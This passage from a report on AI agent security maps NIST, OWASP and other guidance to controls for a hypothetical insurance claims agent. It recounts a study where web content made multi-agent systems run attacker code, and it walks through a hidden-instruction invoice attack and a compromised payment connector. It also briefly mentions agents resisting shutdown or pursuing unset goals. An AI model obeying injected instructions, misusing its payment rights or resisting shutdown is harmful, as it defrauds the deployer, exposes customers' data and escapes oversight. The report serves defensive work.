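In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Harold Triedman, Rishi Jha and Vitaly Shmatikov tested systems in which a coordinating agent directs several others. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, malicious web content led the systems to run an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the coordinating software. Some attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection. One agent would report the malicious content as a problem, and the coordinator would ask another agent to solve it by running the code. Newer models would probably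 resist more of these attacks, but the coordinator would still have to act on reports from agents that have read untrusted text.

Authority should narrow each time an agent passes on a task. The handler's token might cover the whole claim. The intake agent would receive only the right to read one email, and the coverage agent only the right to read one policy. Neither of them could grant rights beyond its own to the payment agent. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry these limits along a chain of people and agents.

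Narrow delegation fails if the payment agent also has a permanent right to pay anyone. A misled intake agent could send it a message saying that a supervisor had approved £2,000, and the payment agent would pay, misusing its own rights as Hardy's compiler did. The payment agent should have no payment rights until the insurer's software has checked coverage and issued it a token for a particular claim and amount. A digital signature on the message would show which agent had sent it, but not whether someone had misled that agent.

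Deployers need to be even more cautious with agents from other companies. If builders began using agents to submit invoices, the insurer should treat the agents' messages like any other outside email. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's initial project, so deployers will have to wait longer for detailed guidance on them.

Dividing the work also loses information. A coverage agent that receives only "burst pipe, £1,800" won't see the years of damp in the customer's photograph, which a single agent might have noticed. Each handoff also adds another model call and another place where a task can fail.

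Darapaneni and colleagues recommend an audit record that runs from the original data to the final action, with an entry for each handoff between agents. If the insurer stops the intake agent in an emergency, the tasks it has already handed on will continue, and the record will help staff find and cancel each of them.

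## Applying the recommendations to an agent deployment

None of the 212 actions in the Generative AI Profile covers a system's own permissions, so the profile would not lead the insurer to most of the limits its claims agent needs. The insurer has to combine the profile with other guidance, so it needs to know how much of the problem each document covers.

### How well the frameworks cover agents

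*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scores 16 security and governance frameworks against a long list of threats. The paper was submitted in response to a NIST request for information.

The researchers first wrote an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. A generative model then searched it for threats that a single model would not face and produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the final list had 193 items in nine categories. Each framework scored 1 on an item if it gave minimal guidance, 2 if its guidance was moderate or indirect, and 3 if it gave a direct and specific remedy. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

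| Framework | Items with any coverage | Items with a direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security documents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services researchers | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework reached 48.7%. The Generative AI Profile was in the lowest group, below 40.9%. Nguyen and colleagues judged that it partly covers prompt injection, supply chains and data poisoning, but they found no controls for checking an agent's memory, verifying trust between agents or monitoring agents while they run.

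These percentages look more precise than they are. A model generated the threats by reasoning about system descriptions, and the researchers warn that these attacks are plausible but unconfirmed. In describing their method, they mention no comparison between independent scorers. Every item also counts equally. Injection has seven items, or 3.6% of the total, while non-determinism (an agent behaving differently on the same input) has 34, or 17.6%. A general recommendation to monitor behaviour could therefore raise a framework's score much more than a reliable defence against injection would.

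The comparison between NIST's documents isn't quite fair either, because the researchers scored the AI Risk Management Framework together with NIST's detailed taxonomy of attacks but scored the profile alone. An organisation would normally use the profile alongside the framework, as NIST intends.

One of the study's headline findings contradicts its results. According to the abstract, no framework achieves majority coverage of any category, but OWASP averaged 2.16 on the 19 identity items. That is a total of 41 points, 22 above the minimum of 19. Each item can add at most two points above the minimum, so at least 11 of the 19 must have scored 2 or 3, which is a majority. The finding may be a misstatement of a different result, that no category's average across all the frameworks reached 1.6.

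The ranking is useful for deciding what to read first, but the insurer can't use it to judge how safe its agent would be, because even the leading framework had a direct remedy for only 28 of the 193 items.

### What the agent-specific documents add

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The guidance is final and voluntary. The examples below apply its ten risks to the claims agent.

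| Code | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Goal hijacking | An invoice tells the agent to pay a new account |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent pays the right customer ten times |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | An intruder uses the agent's token on other claims |
| ASI04 | Supply chain | The connector's supplier ships a tampered version |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script attached to an email |
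| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a customer affects later claims |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | A forged message confirms that a policy covers the damage |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One misread policy term leads to hundreds of wrong payments |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust | A persuasive summary gets a claims handler to approve a payment |
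| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent pursues a goal that the insurer did not set |

OWASP presents the list as a starting point. The accompanying documents are more specific than anything in NIST's profile. They recommend checking each tool call before it runs, issuing short-lived credentials, pinning tools by their hashes and being able to restore an agent's memory to an earlier state.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. The profile follows NIST's four functions, so an organisation that already uses NIST's Generative AI Profile can add it without starting again. It covers risks that NIST's profile leaves out, such as agents gaining privileges without permission or resisting shutdown. It is voluntary academic guidance, not a NIST publication.

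Berkeley's researchers recommend governing an agent in proportion to its autonomy. Osmond and Jego object to treating autonomy as a scale, because the important change comes when a developer puts a model in a loop and gives it tools. The claims agent follows nearly the same steps every time, so it might rank low on an autonomy scale even though it can send money to strangers. The insurer should therefore set controls according to what the agent can do as well as how independently it works.

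NIST's control overlays could fill the gap on permissions. An overlay is a set of controls selected from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapted for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. An outline for predictive AI followed in January 2026. Until the agent overlays are final, the insurer can use the catalogue, where control AC-6 already requires least privilege.

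According to Madatha, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, covers agents' identity, authorisation, monitoring and ability to work together. It is a programme of work, not a standard, so a supplier cannot claim to comply with it. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA mainly concern incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The first recommendation is particularly useful to deployers, because it has them decide which tools and data an agent may use before they build it. NIST's profile covers testing and suppliers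 in much more detail.

### From suggested actions to controls

The insurer could start with the 78 actions that NIST tagged with information security or value chain, drop those meant only for developers, and then look for relevant actions under the profile's other tags. Each action it keeps needs a specific control, an owner and a test that the control could fail.

The table shows the main controls for the claims agent. The insurer, not NIST, chose the numbers. A dagger (†) marks a component whose control comes from another source because the profile has no matching action.

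| Component | Threat | Suggested action | Control | Owner | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | Staff overlook a component after a supplier's break-in | GV-1.6-003 | Inventory entry linking each component to its supplier, keys and permissions | Deployer | In an unannounced drill, staff trace the connector within an hour |
| Gateway | An unlisted company receives claims data | GV-6.1-007 | Register of everyone who can read claims, matched to the permitted network destinations | Deployer | A test connection to any other destination fails |
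| Payment connector | The supplier ships an altered tool | GV-6.1-009 | Signed releases as a condition of purchase, with a pinned version and tool description | Third party signs, deployer checks | The agent refuses a test copy with one changed word |
| Keys held by the gateway | A thief uses them | GV-6.2-003 | Rehearsed plan, with a named owner, for replacing every key | Deployer | After the rehearsal, all the old keys fail |
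| Retrieval model, if the insurer fine-tunes it | It starts to fetch the wrong policy terms | MP-4.1-007 | New tests after each round of training | Deployer, now also a developer | Scores on the same 200 questions before and after |
| Whole agent | A serious threat has no control | MS-2.7-001 | Threat list with a likelihood, a possible loss and a control for each entry | Deployer, with the developer answering for the hosted weights | Each entry has a dated test or a manager's signed acceptance |
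| Hosted model | A document redirects the agent | MS-2.7-007 | Attacks by testers who can revise them, before launch and after each model change | Developer tests the model, deployer tests the agent | Separate counts of attempts, successes and wrong payments |
| Stop procedure | Staff hesitate while losses grow | MG-2.4-004 | Written triggers, such as one payment to an unknown account | Deployer | After a practice stop, the system refuses a one-penny payment |
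| Policy documents and model files | Poisoned text or malware arrives from outside | MG-3.1-002 | Approval of every new document and a scan of every file | Deployer | A planted test document never reaches the database |
| Fallback model | It makes mistakes that the main model did not | MG-3.1-003 | Trial on past claims, then a lower payment limit | Deployer | Dated results for the exact version in use |
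| Reading step † | Instructions in an email reach the planner | None (CaMeL) | A model without tools returns only an amount, a date and a cause from a fixed list | Deployer | A planted sentence never reaches the next step |
| Payment tool † | A misled agent pays the wrong account | None (ASI02) | Policy engine that takes the payee from the insurer's records | Deployer | The engine refuses a set of forbidden payments before each release |
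| Agent's token † | An intruder reuses it | None (ASI03) | Ten-minute token for a single claim | Deployer | A token for one claim fails on another |
| Saved notes † | A false note affects later claims | None (ASI06) | No notes carried from one claim to the next | Deployer | A phrase planted in one claim never appears in another's prompt |
| Bank account † | The connector changes a payment after the policy check | None (ordinary banking practice) | The bank accepts only payees that the insurer has registered with it directly, and enforces its own payment limits | Third party | The bank refuses a test payment to an unregistered account |

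The insurer owns most of the controls even though other companies make most of the components. It can test its own policy engine whenever it likes, but it would have to negotiate for evidence about the gateway's internal security.

MP-4.1-007 and MG-3.1-003 overlap, since both involve new tests after fine-tuning. One test report could satisfy both actions for a fine-tuned model. MG-3.1-003 also covers models whose developers never tested them for the task, so it applies to the fallback model even if the insurer doesn't modify it.

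If the insurer could not build everything at once, it should start with the policy engine and the bank's limits, because they would restrict losses from several kinds of attack, including ones not on the threat list. An inventory and a threat list can't block a payment, although staff would need both to maintain the other controls.

### A malicious email

Suppose a policyholder sends in a £900 invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to report a cost of £1,950, pay a new bank account and attach other customers' files to its reply.

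The model that reads the invoice has no field for a bank account in its output and no access to other customers' files, so those two instructions have no effect. The model might still report £1,950. That amount would pass the policy engine's checks because the claim is open, the amount is below £2,000 and the policyholder's account is already on file, and the insurer would overpay by £1,050.

The hidden text has gained the policyholder little, because a false invoice for £1,950 would have had the same result without any attack on the model. The remaining risk is mostly ordinary insurance fraud, and the insurer's usual fraud checks still apply.

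An organised group could repeat the trick on 20 policies. Suppose staff check a random 5% of automatic payments against the original invoices and recognise every false reading. The chance that they miss all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so they would catch at least one about 64% of the time. Until then, the group could take up to £40,000 without exceeding the daily cap on an average day.

Some privacy risk remains too. If the fraudster has broken into a customer's mailbox, even a correctly addressed reply could reveal that customer's policy details. The agent should therefore leave such details out of its emails and direct customers to a page where they must log in.

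### A compromised connector

Now suppose an attacker takes over the servers of the payment connector's supplier and leaves the tool's description unchanged. The hash still matches, so the agent loads the tool and makes a correct request to pay a customer £900. The policy engine approves the request. The connector then replaces the customer's account with the attacker's and reports success.

None of the controls on the model would help. The connector could also create payments that the agent never requested. These would bypass the policy engine, so the insurer's £220,000 daily cap would not limit them if only the policy engine enforced it.

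In the finished design, the bank enforces the same cap, refuses unregistered payees and limits each payee to £2,000 a day. The attacker could still send money to accomplices who were genuine policyholders or registered builders, but would need 110 of them to reach the cap in one day. Payments to honest customers would be a nuisance, but the insurer could ask for most of that money back. An hourly comparison of the bank's records with the policy engine's log would reveal the false payments, although a fast attacker could reach the cap before the first comparison.

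The insurer would also have to assume that the attacker had copied the names, account numbers and amounts in every payment the connector had handled. Revoking the connector's access would not recover them. While the connector was off, staff would have to pay claims by hand.

The deployment could lose much more through the connector than through the email, even though guidance on agents focuses more on prompt injection. A list of approved payees at the bank, which does not involve AI, is the control that most limits the loss through the connector.

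### What organisations have done

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems (2025)*, by Ghosh and colleagues, includes a case study that tested AIRA, a research assistant, in 22 attack scenarios across nine risk categories and tracked how each attack spread through the system. The researchers describe the results as early and specific to AIRA's configuration. An automated judge agreed with people 76.8% of the time, so it misjudged many individual cases. The researchers also didn't measure how useful the agent was, which matters to anyone adding controls because an agent that refuses every claim would pass most security tests.

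The US Defense Department has built frameworks into its procedures. Its December 2024 generative AI toolkit sets checkpoints across seven stages of a product's life. A July 2025 guide links threats from MITRE ATLAS to the department's existing security controls and covers the secure destruction of model weights at the end of a system's life. Both documents describe what the department expects, but not how well its programmes have met those expectations.

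In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that generative AI uses at 11 selected civilian agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The figures came from the agencies' own inventories, so large organisations can keep such lists, but a count of uses doesn't show what each system has permission to do.

Surveys suggest that many companies lack this basic information about their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in 2025 for Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Only 21% said their organisation kept a real-time inventory of its agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person in all their environments.

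SailPoint, another identity-software company, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities. It found that 82% of their organisations used agents, while 44% had policies to secure them. Four in five said agents had taken unintended actions, such as opening systems they were not supposed to use. Both sponsors sell products for these problems, and an "unintended action" can range from a harmless mistake to a serious breach.

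Evidence from public code avoids the problem of sponsored questions. Madatha found declared permissions in fewer than 1% of agent configuration files, compared with about 33% of the files that control automated workflows on GitHub. Companies can set permissions elsewhere, and the detection software is unreliable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers have not yet extended the habit of declaring permissions to agents.

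### Evidence that guidance reduces harm

None of this adoption evidence compares incidents at organisations that follow the guidance with those at similar organisations that don't. An inventory might reduce harm, or careful organisations might both keep inventories and have fewer incidents for other reasons.

IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 breached organisations, found that 13% had suffered breaches of AI models or applications. Of these, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. This widely quoted figure doesn't show that access controls prevent breaches, because the report gives no matching figure for organisations without such a breach, which could have lacked the controls just as often.

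Evidence for individual controls is better. The CaMeL paper measured how well its design resisted injected instructions and how many tasks it could still complete. Madatha tested a set of controls for coding agents by deliberately breaking their rules, and each control enforced its rule. These tests show that the controls work as intended, but not how often real attackers would have broken those rules or whether developers would work around the controls.

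The closest comparison from ordinary security is Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for five basic technical controls. The British government says that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Organisations that seek the certificate are probably more careful to begin with, which would account for some of the difference. The scheme also has specific requirements that an assessor can check, such as installing important updates within 14 days. The figure therefore supports, at most, the use of specific controls like those in the claims-agent table, and is little evidence of the value of a general policy.

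The insurer can collect better evidence about its own agent by running the same 500 attacks against two isolated copies, one with the new controls and one without, and comparing the wrong payments each makes. It should also run 500 honest claims through both copies to find out how many payments the controls delay.

### Framework mapping as a security method

Mapping means matching an organisation's controls to the entries in a published framework. Its main advantage is that an outside list can reveal something nobody in the organisation thought of. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy (2026)* compares a set of AI audit categories with NIST's twelve risks. The categories covered seven risks directly and four partially, but omitted intellectual property. Starting from the taxonomy's categories would not have exposed this gap, because the table would have had no row for intellectual property. The insurer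 should likewise start with the framework and look for a control that matches each entry.

Mapping a product to a list of risks can also show a buyer what it doesn't cover. *SingGuard-NSFA (2026)* describes a guardrail that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. Its categories match six of OWASP's ten agentic risks. Sandboxing, audit logs and supply-chain integrity are outside its scope, so the buyer would have to handle them separately.

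A coverage percentage can mislead because a seller could choose which list to measure against. The same product's categories match 80% of OWASP's list for language-model applications, 60% of OWASP's agentic top ten and 47% of a longer OWASP list of agentic threats.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk (2026)*, a study of what insurance policies cover, lists 55 threats and acknowledges that the total depends partly on how finely it divides them. It keeps overlapping entries because insurers refer to the OWASP and MITRE catalogues, and because two similar attacks may fall under different policies. Using shared labels can therefore help the claims agent's owner talk to its insurer, even if counting those labels is a poor way to measure risk.

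Many matches are also loose. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, has a published mapping to NIST's profile that grades each match. Action GV-1.3-003, on testing for dangerous capabilities, scores 10 and falls entirely within one of the catalogue's controls. Many other actions "intersect" with a control and score 5. GV-1.3-001, on setting risk levels, has no matching control. An organisation could fully implement a control that intersects with an action and still leave most of the action undone.

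Frameworks also arrive late. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action (2026)* counts 14 months between the release of the Model Context Protocol and the first governance standard for agents in January 2026. It estimates the comparable delay at about six years for database injection and four for internet-connected devices. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and 14 months is still a long time in a field where new attacks appear every month. An organisation that relied only on mapping would have had no agent standard to map to during those months.

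Osmond and Jego raise a deeper objection, arguing that NIST's approach to testing suits systems with fixed outputs but fails for agents, which can reach a goal through steps nobody planned. This is true of tests that check only the final answer. It applies less to the claims agent's controls, because a tester can check that the policy engine blocks a forbidden payment regardless of the steps that led to the request. The objection is stronger for a general office assistant, whose harmful actions are harder to define in advance.

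Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, considers existing frameworks broadly adequate for agents that a company designs and runs within its own boundaries, but insufficient for open networks in which agents from many owners find and deal with one another. The claims agent belongs to the first group for now, so mapping is worth the insurer's time to find gaps and assign owners, provided that separate tests show whether the controls work. If builders' agents began to negotiate repairs directly with the claims agent, the insurer would have to redo the mapping, because it built its current table on the assumption that outsiders send only documents.
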